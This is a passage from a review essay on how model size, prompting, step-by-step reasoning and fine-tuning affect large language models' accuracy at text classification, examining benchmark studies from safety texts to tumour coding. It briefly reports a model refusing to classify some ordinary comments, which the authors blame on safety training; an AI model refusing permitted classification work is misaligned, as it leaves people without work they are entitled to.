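The smallest model's few-shot scores of 100%, 0% and 0%, identical in all five runs, suggest that it answered "suicide and self-harm" every time. A model could get the same mean, 33.3%, by ignoring the texts. The 100% shows only that the model never missed a text about suicide or self-harm, not how often it wrongly gave that label to other texts, so it doesn't support Pinzuti and colleagues' description of perfect performance in detecting suicide. Without examples, the same model scored zero on every type of harm, so it must have called the texts safe or given answers that matched no label.

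The texts are also artificial. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, turn each of 15,869 posts from public mental health datasets into three short scene descriptions: one hopeful, one distressed but free of explicit harm, and one containing a specific harm. Each description's label is the type GPT-3.5 was asked to write, and the researchers made no clinical judgements of their own. They acknowledge that a classifier could pick up on the style of the generated texts, which would inflate its scores.

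GPT-3.5 also chose the type of harm, and the types overlap. Its instructions listed holding a gun to one's own head as an example of "guns and illegal weapons", although it fits "suicide and self-harm" at least as well. The 70-billion-parameter model got only 40% of the weapons texts right in a single few-shot run, and part of that error probably comes from the labels. A fine-tuned model can learn how GPT-3.5 tended to label such cases, which would raise its score on this test without making it any better at classifying messages from real people.

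### How label wording changes the ranking

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 900 real Reddit comments responding to three claims that PolitiFact had rated mostly false or worse, such as the claim that one couple owns almost all the water in California. Human annotators sorted the comments into "belief", "fact-check" and "other", with 300 in each class. The models chose from three generic labels, such as "spreads misinformation", or from six labels written for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse", which the researchers mapped back to the three classes. The table shows macro F1 averaged over the three claims.

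| Model | Generic labels | Claim-specific labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is more capable than Claude Haiku, but it scored well below Haiku with generic labels. With claim-specific labels, it had the highest score on all three claims. A study that used only the generic labels would have wrongly concluded that the more capable model was less accurate.

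Lee and colleagues also write that the 8-billion-parameter Llama matches the 70-billion one, but their data don't show that the two are equal and give weak evidence that the larger model is slightly better. With generic labels, it scored 4 points higher overall and was ahead in all five parts of the data. The difference was significant until they corrected for making 17 comparisons, which raised p from 0.014 to 0.128.

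The averages combine changes in opposite directions. As Llama grew from 3 to 8 to 70 billion parameters, F1 on fact-checking comments rose from 0.43 to 0.45 to 0.60, while F1 on belief fell from 0.47 to 0.32 to 0.24. Sonnet did worst on belief, at 0.17. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its safety training, which they think makes it less likely to label a comment as misinformation. They point to its refusals to classify some comments, but it refused only 5 of the 900, and an older version of Sonnet classified those instead.

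A better explanation for Sonnet's poor initial results may be that it applied the generic label "spreads misinformation" more literally than the annotators did. Their guidelines counted angry comments about billionaires as belief in the water claim, and ridicule and political jokes as belief in a claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach. A careful reader given only the generic label would not apply it to an angry joke. When the labels for the water claim included "outrage", Sonnet's F1 on belief reached 0.72.

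No prompted model came near human consistency. Two annotators agreed on 83% of the comments, and RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset, reached a macro F1 of 0.62.

### Predicting the majority and predicting disagreement

Accuracy measures how often a model picks the label most annotators chose. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, also asked models to estimate what share of annotators would give a label, such as calling a post hate speech. If three of five annotators say yes, a model that answers 100% gets the majority label right but overestimates the share by 40 percentage points.

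The researchers tested models with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters on five datasets, which covered hate speech, emotions in online comments and preferences between chatbot answers. They tested each dataset with and without examples in the prompt and with three kinds of reasoning, for a total of 30 settings.

Larger models tended to predict the majority label better in 26 of the 30 settings. On a random sample of items, they came closer to the true share in 21 settings. But on items where at least a third of the annotators disagreed with the majority, they came closer in only 17, and about 15 would be expected by chance. Each trend is based on five model sizes from more than one family, so a single setting is weak evidence, but the contrast between 26 and 17 is fairly clear.

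In four of the five datasets, small encoders fine-tuned on thousands of annotated items came closer to the true shares on these disputed items than the best prompted model did. A prompted model's prediction of how people would disagree is therefore a poor replacement for repeated human labels when researchers estimate a task's ceiling, and using a larger model doesn't help much.

### Recent models on established datasets

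*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested nine models on five well-known datasets between December 2025 and February 2026. The tasks were to identify the topic of a news item (AG News), the kind of answer a question needs (TREC), the sentiment of a sentence from a film review (SST-2), and irony and sarcasm in tweets. The table shows the models' accuracy when they answered without examples or reasoning.

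| Model | Released | News topic | Question type | Sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | March 2025 | 76.4% | 72.5% | 91.1% | 46.7% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 72.0% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | March 2025 | 78.5% | 80.2% | 92.1% | 49.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 83.1% | 86.3% | 92.8% | 67.1% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 82.3% | 86.3% | 94.0% | 71.6% | 58.8% |
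| Kimi-K2 | September 2025 | 84.9% | 87.9% | 94.7% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | 85.6% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 79.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 87.9% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 79.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 85.4% | 82.8% |

The large models score almost the same on sentiment. The last five rows of the sentiment column differ by 0.8 points, about seven of the 872 sentences, and a model with 4 billion parameters is less than four points behind them. The cleanest comparison of sizes is between the two Qwen models, because they belong to the same series. Going from the 8-billion-parameter model to the largest one cuts the error by a third on sentiment, 44% on news topics, half on question types and 59% on irony.

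The best models are still pulling ahead on irony and sarcasm, with GPT-5.2 leading the next model by 6 points on irony and by 8 points of macro F1 on sarcasm. In the sarcasm dataset, people labeled their own tweets, and a stranger reading only the tweet may often be unable to tell whether it is sarcastic. The ceiling on that dataset could therefore be well below 100%, and we can't tell from these scores how close GPT-5.2 is to it.

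A later release date doesn't guarantee a better classifier. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out 17 months after GPT-4o-mini, but the two are within about a point of each other on the first three tasks. Qwen3-8B is newer than the Llama model of the same size and does worse on four of the five tasks. GPT-5.2 beats GPT-4o-mini on every task, by 1.7 points on sentiment and 27 on sarcasm, but it is a full-sized model and GPT-4o-mini is a light version of an older one, so the gain could come from size, better training or both.

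### A plateau on medical exams

The clearest claim of a plateau under prompting comes from multiple-choice medical exams. In *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models on almost 11,000 questions from three Italian exams. Each question had its own five options, so this is not classification with a fixed list of labels.

Average accuracy was 13% for models with up to 1 billion parameters, 30% for up to 5 billion, 47% for up to 10 billion and 78% for up to 50 billion. It was 86.8% for models with between 50 and 100 billion and 85.9% for models above 100 billion. Buonocore and colleagues conclude that there is little or no need for models with more than 100 billion parameters on this task.

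The plateau in these averages depends on giving the three exams equal weight. The largest models beat the 50 to 100 billion parameter group on the medical school admission test (86.1% against 81.1%) and the licensing exam (89.4% against 86.8%). They did worse only on the test for entering specialist training (82.3% against 92.3%), which has just 966 questions but counts for a third of the average. If every question counted equally, the largest models would average 87.8% and the 50 to 100 billion group 85.6%. GPT-4o scored 96% on the specialist test and the largest Llama 94%, so some other model in the largest group must have done far worse.

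The sizes of the closed models are also estimates. The best model in the group with 50 to 100 billion parameters is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers' own list gives its size as more than 100 billion.

Accuracy may still have been levelling off. The best model in each of the top two groups scored about 91%, although all 37 models date from August 2024 or earlier. In the Llama 3.1 family, correct answers on the specialist test rose from 604 at 8 billion parameters to 912 at 405 billion, and all three sizes missed the same 19 questions.

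Buonocore and colleagues argue that the exams were not simply too easy, because the largest Llama missed some questions that the smaller ones answered correctly. But Singh found that in most pairs of models with identical accuracy, each model missed questions the other got right, so this would happen whether or not the exams were too easy.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also use more computation on each text by writing out its reasoning before it gives a label. This is scaling during use rather than training. Like other kinds of scaling, it can bring a model closer to the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling.

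Guo and colleagues compared direct answers with several forms of reasoning. The table shows averages over their five datasets for the six models that they also let reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

| Model | Direct answer | Long reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.4% | 80.7% | +14.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.6% | 84.0% | +5.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 80.1% | 85.6% | +5.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 90.1% | +1.4 |
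| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 84.5% | 84.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 84.0% | 83.2% | −0.8 |

The gap between the larger and smaller Qwen models shrank from 17.6 points when both answered directly to 2.5 when both reasoned. Almost all of the gain from reasoning was on irony and sarcasm. On sentiment, no model's score changed by much more than a point.

Qwen3-8B's gain from long reasoning may not reflect a better understanding of sarcasm. Its direct answers to a two-option question were right 32% of the time, so reversing every answer would have given 68%, the same as with long reasoning. It had probably been labeling far too many tweets sarcastic, and reasoning made it do so less often.

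Prompting models to reason sometimes made them much less accurate. When Guo and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to think step by step, its accuracy fell from 72% to 62% on irony and from 78% to 56% on sarcasm. Gemini did best on irony and news topics when it answered directly. Tree of thoughts, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the most promising one, cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news topics from 83% to 49%. The more elaborate reasoning methods often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

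*Reasoning or Overthinking* (Vamvourellis, 2025) similarly found that models agreed more closely with expert labels of the sentiment of financial texts when they answered directly than when they reasoned first. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3-mini.

Even where reasoning raises accuracy, it can make a classifier less useful. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for unsafe text and checks for answers that a source document doesn't support. A company that runs such a filter can tolerate few false alarms, so the study set the cut-off to flag at most 1% of harmless texts and measured recall, the share of unsafe texts caught. QwQ-32B, a prompted reasoning model, caught 30.6% when it answered directly and 16.8% after reasoning. Recall for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, fell from 40.0% to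 13.8%. Overall accuracy generally rose with reasoning.

This is because reasoning pushed the models towards certainty, even when they were wrong. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. Once many mistakes have scores near 100%, no cut-off can remove them without losing most of the texts that the filter should catch. Reasoning did help on a set of questions about COVID-19 where it caused few false alarms, raising recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. Averaging the scores from direct and reasoned answers raised recall to 79.2%.

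Training for reasoning also hurt the models in Ni and colleagues' study of disagreement. The study tested how well models predicted the split in annotators' labels on disputed items. Models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with a single checkable answer did better than comparable ordinary models in only 9 of 50 settings, and making them reason longer did not reliably help. The researchers read 40 items on which the two kinds of model disagreed. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions on disputed items in 35 of 50 settings, so the training is a more likely cause of the reasoning models' weaker results than the reasoning itself.

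### What else changes along with size

Model family can matter more than size. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have the same number of parameters, but Llama scored 77.5% on sarcasm and Qwen scored 32.1%. Comparing sizes within one family avoids this problem only if the versions match. Pinzuti and colleagues used Llama 3.2 for the two smallest models, 3.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The only large jump in their first table coincides with a change of version, so later improvements in training may explain part of it.

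Many researchers also quantise large models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, which sometimes lowers accuracy. Pinzuti and colleagues quantised every model, Lee and colleagues only the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Buonocore and colleagues only their larger models. In the last two studies, any lost accuracy would make scaling look less useful than it is.

Training a model to follow written instructions, known as instruction tuning, changes how the model treats the names of labels. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, put examples with reversed labels in the prompt, so that a positive review was labeled "negative". Small models mostly kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. A larger OpenAI model followed the examples, and its accuracy against the true labels fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of Google's PaLM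 models fell as low as 31%, but their instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing.

If a dataset uses a word in an unusual sense, as the Reddit study did with "belief", examples in the prompt are likely to help a large model more than a small one, though an instruction-tuned model may still use the ordinary sense. The researchers used only 100 test items per dataset and the models are several years old, so the exact sizes at which behaviour changed may not apply to current models.

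Format errors can also distort comparisons between model sizes. On the Italian exams, the smallest models averaged 13%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, partly because they often failed to name any option. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each label, as Chegini and colleagues did. Buonocore and colleagues had no access to these probabilities for the closed models, so they searched the generated text for an answer instead.

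## What does fine-tuning add, and does size still matter afterwards?

Prompted models differ in how well they process the texts, but also in how they interpret label names and how reliably they answer in the right format. Fine-tuning teaches every model the same labels and format, so it should reduce the last two differences. On the emotional safety texts, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters matched a prompted one with 70 billion. If larger models still score higher after all of them are fine-tuned, the more likely reason is that they were pre-trained at a larger scale.

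### How adaptation works

Developers often adapt a model in two stages. The first, which is optional, is domain adaptation, or further pre-training on text from the field. It requires a lot of text but no labels, and one adapted model can serve many classification tasks. The second is fine-tuning on labelled examples, which teaches the model a particular task.

Many classifiers get a new output layer for this, with one output per label. The network turns a text into a list of numbers h, and the new layer calculates a score w_k · h for each label k, where w_k is a list of weights for that label. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

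p(k) = exp(w_k · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h)

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to lower −log p(correct label). A classifier trained this way on a fixed list of labels cannot give an answer outside that list, but adding a label requires more training.

Alternatively, developers keep the original output layer and train the model to write the label as text. One model can then learn dozens of tasks with different labels, and users can describe a new task to it in words. It may still write something that matches no label, though this becomes rare with training.

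Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the network, which takes a lot of memory for a model with billions of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights instead. Next to a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, it adds the product of two small matrices, and only these two change during training:

new W = W + (α/r) × B × A

B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a fixed scaling factor. The rank r is usually small, such as 8 or 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers often also quantise the frozen weights to 4 bits each, a combination known as QLoRA.

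These savings can lower accuracy. In *A Study on Text Classification in the Age of Large Language Models*, Trust and Minghim (2024) found that accuracy fell from 81% to 77.8% when they replaced full fine-tuning with LoRA. Accuracy was 85.7% when they fine-tuned models at 16 bits per weight, 74.9% at 8 bits and 71.1% at 4 bits.

### Domain adaptation against size

Support staff at Cash App, a payment service, answer many customers with ready-made templates. Wyatte, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Classification in Large Language Models*, trained models to predict which of 640 templates an employee had chosen. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that share a design and pre-training text and so differ in little besides size. They continued pre-training on up to 29 billion tokens of past support conversations, then added an output layer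 with one output per template and updated all the weights on about 125,000 labelled messages. They tested the models on a similar number of messages from different support cases.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy without domain adaptation | Accuracy with domain adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 45.4% | 51.1% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 48.6% | 53.8% |
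| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 50.0% | 55.1% |

Domain adaptation added between 5.1 and 5.7 points to the Pythia models. The largest model, nearly seven times the size of the smallest, scored 4.5 points higher than it without adaptation and 4.0 points higher with it. The smallest adapted model beat the largest unadapted one.

The gain per doubling of parameters shows how quickly returns diminish. Going from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters is 1.77 doublings (log₂(1.4/0.41)), and going from 1.4 to 2.8 billion is one. The adapted models gained 1.5 points per doubling over the lower range and 1.4 over the upper one, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. Without adaptation, the gains were 1.8 and 1.3 points, respectively.

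Each doubling of model size removed about 3% of the adapted models' errors over both ranges. That percentage would have shrunk if the error rate were near a floor. But at 3% per doubling, halving the errors would take about 23 doublings, or a model several million times as large.

Returns diminish faster on the measure that matters most to the staff, which is whether the right template is among the model's five most probable, the ones they see. It was for 80.7% of messages with the smallest adapted model, 84.0% with the middle one and 85.1% with the largest. Each doubling in model size removed about 10% of the remaining misses between the smallest and middle models, and about 7% between the middle and largest. Wyatte and colleagues had to stop the domain adaptation of the larger models early to save computation, so these figures may slightly understate the value of size.

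More text from the field could substitute for a larger model. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on about 27 billion tokens of support conversations had about the same classification loss as one with 2.8 billion parameters trained on about 3 billion tokens. The smaller model therefore needed about nine times as much unlabelled text to match one twice its size.

Wyatte and colleagues also found that classification loss varied linearly with language modelling loss on support conversations, for all three sizes. They suggest this is because the new layer reads the network's output at the last token, so predicting the template resembles predicting one more token. This link between upstream and downstream performance is much cleaner than the irregular curves on many benchmark tasks, though it was shown only for loss, in one field and with one design.

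Pre-training on the right field mattered in a study of scientific writing. In *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review*, Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 25 models to label sentences by their role, such as "result", "limitation" or "research gap". They trained on 490 sentences labelled by experts, and some runs added 1,960 variants written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. BERT and SciBERT each have 110 million parameters, but SciBERT was pre-trained on scientific papers. SciBERT reached an F1 of 92.8%, against 86.1% for BERT, and tied with the best text-generating model below 4 billion parameters.

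Size still helped on average. The seven text-generating models below 4 billion parameters had a mean F1 of 89.2%, the six with 7 or 8 billion had 92.2%, and the four in the largest group had 94.5%. The largest group includes the overall winner, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, at 96.4%, although OpenAI has not disclosed its size. The test had only 140 sentences, and GPT-4o-mini's lead over SciBERT is about five sentences. Each score is also the best of two training set-ups for encoders but of up to four for most other models, which favours the other models. Size did not reliably predict how individual models ranked, as OLMo, with 1 billion parameters, beat a Llama model with 3 billion by more than six points.

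### How far fine-tuning closes the gap between sizes

On some tasks, the gap almost disappears. In *Advancing Single and Multi-Task Text Classification Through Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) updated all the weights of encoders and Llama models on two datasets. 20 Newsgroups contains posts from 20 online discussion groups, and MASSIVE contains voice assistant commands, each labeled with one of 60 intents. The table shows accuracy without examples in the prompt.

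| Model | Newsgroup, prompted | Newsgroup, fine-tuned | Intent, prompted | Intent, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | – | 86.7% | – | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | – | 88.1% | – | 90.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 25.1% | 89.5% | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 64.1% | 91.2% | 60.8% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 52.2% | 91.6% | 61.7% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 69.5% | 91.5% | 78.9% | 90.8% |

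Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two sizes of Llama 3 from 17 points to at most 0.2 on both tasks. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model beat RoBERTa-large, an encoder about 200 times smaller. The lead was clear on newsgroups, where the Llama model made 29% fewer errors. On intents it was 0.7 points, about 21 of 2,974 commands, which could be due to chance.

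The prompted scores are probably too low. With five examples in the prompt, every untuned model, including GPT-4, scored exactly 0% on newsgroups, which is worse than guessing. The models must have been answering in a format the scoring did not accept, so part of the gain from fine-tuning here came from learning the expected format.

Fine-tuning also taught the models a naming convention. Zhao and colleagues merged the 20 groups into seven by the first part of their names, so "talk.religion.misc" became "talk". Merging labels cannot lower the highest achievable accuracy, yet GPT-4's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 74.5%. A label such as "talk" gives little information about a post's content. The accuracy of the fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters rose from 91.6% to 96.3%.

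Tumour coding has far more labels and leaves more room for larger models to do better. German hospitals must record each tumour under ICD-10, a classification of diseases, and ICD-O, which has separate codes for the tumour's location. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (Lenz, Ortiz Rosario et al., 2025) used LoRA to train eight models on about 518,000 questions and answers made from public code catalogues. It tested them on 2,024 short diagnoses from a hospital in Mainz.

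The researchers calculated accuracy over valid answers only, but in the table, answers that match no code count as wrong. This lowers some scores from before fine-tuning and hardly changes those from after it. A full ICD-10 code names a specific diagnosis, and its first three characters give the broader category.

| Model | Full code, before | Full code, after | Category, before | Category, after |
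|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.9% | 40.6% | 19.5% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.6% | 45.1% | 46.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.5% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 77.3% |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | 8.9% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 16.7% | 48.7% | 67.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 12.0% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 79.6% |
| Mixtral, 47 billion | 6.7% | 47.7% | 63.9% | 83.2% |
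| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 23.7% | 57.5% | 74.0% | 83.2% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two Llama models from 28 points to 6 on categories, but only from 18 to 12 on full codes. Putting three or five examples in the prompt helped much less; five examples changed accuracy on full codes by between −1.2 and +4.3 points.

### The estimated maximum for tumour coding

Some of the hospital's diagnoses are too short to determine a code. For example, "renal tumour of the right kidney" doesn't specify whether the tumour is malignant, so three codes fit. Two reviewers read 100 diagnoses to judge how often the text was sufficient, and settled their disagreements with colleagues.

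| Score | Estimated maximum | Likely range of the maximum | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 category | 89% | 81–94% | 83% |
| ICD-10 full code | 70% | 60–79% | 58% |
| ICD-O location, category | 91% | 84–96% | 67% |
| ICD-O location, full code | 65% | 55–74% | 40% |

Only the ICD-10 category score reached the likely range. The location scores fell far short, and Lenz and colleagues found many errors even where the text made the location clear. The location catalogue has 1,338 descriptions, against 13,600 for tumour diagnoses, and fewer synonyms. The models' training therefore gave them less chance to learn how doctors write about locations, a limit that is not inherent to the task.

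A model can exceed these maxima by guessing the most common code when a text leaves several open. Most kidney tumours in a cancer centre's records are probably malignant, so guessing the malignant code would often be right. If a model guessed correctly for a third of the 30 in 100 diagnoses that don't determine a full code, the maximum would be 80%.

The effect of fine-tuning on the gap between model sizes looks different when each model is measured by how far it falls short of the estimated maximum score. After fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter Llama fell 12 points short on full codes and 6 on categories, while the 8-billion-parameter one fell 25 and 12 points short. The larger model's shortfall was therefore about half the smaller one's on both scores. Before fine-tuning, it was about 72% of the smaller model's on full codes and 35% on categories. The relative gap therefore grew on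 full codes and shrank on categories. The result for full codes holds at both ends of the likely range for the maximum.

These models differed in more than size. Lenz and colleagues stored the largest ones with 4 bits per weight and trained the smallest at full precision, which puts the larger models at a disadvantage. They also used the same LoRA rank throughout, which favours larger models by giving them more trainable parameters (about 16 million for the larger Llama and about 3.4 million for the smaller one). Training was unstable for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and they had to lower its learning rate, which may explain why it did worse than the 14-billion one. For each model, they reported whichever of five checkpoints did best on the test diagnoses.

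### Tasks that the models had not trained on

Fine-tuning can also help a model with tasks it wasn't trained on. In *A suite of large language models for public health infoveillance*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six sizes of Qwen2.5 to track opinions about health on social media. They used QLoRA to train the models on 96 classification tasks and some question answering, and called the results PH-LLM. They then tested the models on 39 other tasks from separate datasets, such as spotting posts that call vaccines unnecessary. The table shows average F1 without examples in the prompt.

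| Parameters | English, before | English, after | Other languages, before | Other languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.6% | 30.3% | 29.5% | 34.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 36.3% | 39.9% | 34.1% | 42.1% |
| 3 billion | 42.7% | 44.8% | 41.1% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 50.7% | 48.7% | 47.4% | 58.5% |
| 14 billion | 48.9% | 56.0% | 51.5% | 59.6% |
| 32 billion | 52.5% | 57.9% | 55.1% | 61.4% |

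Here fine-tuning raised most of the scores but left the gap between model sizes almost unchanged. The largest model led the smallest by 28.9 points in English before fine-tuning and by 27.6 after. In the other languages, the lead grew from 25.6 to 26.9 points.

Fine-tuned models gained less from added size at the top of the range. Across all six sizes, each doubling added about 4.5 points on average. Between 14 and 32 billion parameters, the gain per doubling was 1.7 points in English and 1.6 in the other languages. Gains from one size to the next are uneven, so these figures alone can't show whether a plateau is near.

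Larger prompted models did worse on some tasks, which the averages don't show. One task was to find Chinese posts that express willingness to have a COVID-19 vaccine. From the smallest to the largest size, the original models' F1 was 73%, 44%, 14%, 8%, 37% and 9%. After fine-tuning it was 74%, 68%, 76%, 82%, 83% and 83%. The smallest original model did about as well as answering "yes" every time, which would score 72.5% because so many of the posts express willingness. The larger original models may have applied "willingness" more strictly than the annotators did. This task accounts for 3.7 of the 6.3 points by which fine-tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average in the other languages.

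### When fine-tuning adds little

Fine-tuning doesn't always improve results. The 7-billion-parameter PH-LLM model lost 2 points on the English tasks, although it gained 11 in the other languages. Training on one set of tasks doesn't guarantee better results on another, even in the same field.

A large model may also have already learned what the fine-tuning data teach. On the broader location categories in tumour coding, fine-tuning on the catalogue raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy from 24% to 59%, counting invalid answers as wrong, while the 70-billion-parameter model went from 68% to 67%.

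Carammia, Iacus and Porro (2024), in *Rethinking Scale*, report that fine-tuning helps less when a model was pre-trained on more text. They compared generations of Llama on classifying tweets by 46 aspects of well-being, and suggest that more thorough pre-training makes a model's weights harder to change through fine-tuning.

A simpler explanation is that such a model starts closer to its limit. In Zhao and colleagues' newsgroup results, fine-tuning added 64 points for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 39 for Llama 3 with 8 billion, which had about eight times as much pre-training text. But it removed similar shares of their errors, 86% for Llama 2 and 82% for Llama 3, so Llama 3's smaller gain mostly reflects its higher starting score. Llama 3 still finished 2 points ahead.

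Repeating the same labelled examples doesn't help for long either. The tumour coding models kept improving on their training questions over five passes through the data, but their ICD-10 scores on the hospital's diagnoses barely moved after the first pass. Wyatte and colleagues stopped after one pass because more training made their Pythia models overfit, meaning they fit the training examples so closely that they did worse on new ones.

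### Explanations as extra training text

A model can learn more from the same labels if it is also trained to write a reason for each one. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to rate chatbot replies and other conversations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how natural they sound. Three language models supplied the ratings and explanations for 10,000 training conversations. Models trained on both ratings and explanations did better than those trained on ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality.

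To find out why, the researchers replaced the explanations with random words. The table shows the error on naturalness ratings, averaged over seven test sets, compared with training on ratings alone.

| Text added to each rating | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Random words from a dictionary | −6% |
| Random words from all the explanations | −14% |
| Random words from explanations of the same rating | −16% |
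| The real explanation | −31% |

Shah and colleagues interpret the gains from random words as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Their models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations stayed stable.

However, even in random order, words from the explanations can teach the model what the ratings mean, because a word like "repetitive" is more likely to appear beside a low rating for naturalness than a high one. Dictionary words are a better test of noise, and they helped little, with results similar to or slightly worse than those from ratings alone on three of the seven test sets. About half of the gain from real explanations remained when their words were shuffled, and the other half depended on the explanations' meaning.

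Six of the seven test sets also use ratings from language models. The seventh has 500 conversations on which two human experts agreed, and on this set the real explanations cut the error by a third. The explanations are used only in training, so, like few-shot examples, they cannot raise the ceiling. Shah and colleagues tested a single model size, so it is unclear whether a larger model would gain as much.

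### When size keeps its advantage

The newsgroup, intent and tumour coding results all compare Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table shows these results together with those for detecting whether a text describes a tumour at all, which Lenz and colleagues also tested. The number of training texts per label is an average that counts each catalogue entry once, although the models saw each entry with several wordings of the question.

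| Task | Labels | Training texts per label | Gap between sizes, prompted | Gap between sizes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or not | 2 | over 13,000 | 2.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Newsgroup | 20 | 565 | 17.3 points | −0.1 points |
| Intent | 60 | 192 | 17.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Tumour category | 136 | 100 | 28.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Full tumour code | 809 | 17 | 18.1 points | 12.4 points |
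| Full location code | 400 | 3 | 12.8 points | 12.3 points |

The larger model keeps its lead where there are many labels and few examples of each. A plausible reason is that a model can learn the distinctions from hundreds of examples per label, but with only three it has to rely on what it learned in pre-training. Larger models retain more rare facts from that stage, such as which code belongs to which part of the body. The PH-LLM results fit this explanation, since those models had no labelled examples of the test tasks and the gap between sizes stayed as wide as before.

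The match between training and test texts could explain the same pattern. The newsgroup and intent models were trained on texts from the same source as the test, while the tumour models were trained on catalogue entries and tested on doctors' notes. Only about a tenth of the notes matched a catalogue entry word for word. The two studies also used different kinds of fine-tuning and different releases of Llama.

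A low ceiling could also close the gap. Every fine-tuned model from RoBERTa-large upwards scored between 90% and 91% on intents, as would be expected if the labels limited accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues did not estimate such a limit. All eight models reached about 99% on the tumour question after fine-tuning, so it was too easy to separate them.

The customer support study fits this pattern less well. It had about 195 labelled messages per template, as many as the intent task had per label, yet larger models still did better. Its Pythia models are much smaller than the Llama models in the table, so they may not have reached the size at which the gains stop. The task is also harder to learn from examples, because the model has to follow a conversation of up to 512 tokens, while a voice command is a single short sentence. Some templates also have far fewer than 195 examples.

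To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train several sizes of one model family on the same task with increasing numbers of labelled examples. If the examples matter most, the gap between sizes should shrink as the number of examples grows. If the gap stays the same, the larger models must be extracting something from the texts that more labels cannot supply.

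## When does a small fine-tuned model match a large prompted one?

A team that can't afford to fine-tune a large model can either prompt one or fine-tune an encoder with a few hundred million parameters. Without labelled examples, the encoder's predictions are no better than guesses, because its new output layer starts from random numbers. With thousands of examples, it usually outperforms the prompted model. The break-even point is the number of labelled examples at which the two score the same.

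### Break-even points on eight tasks

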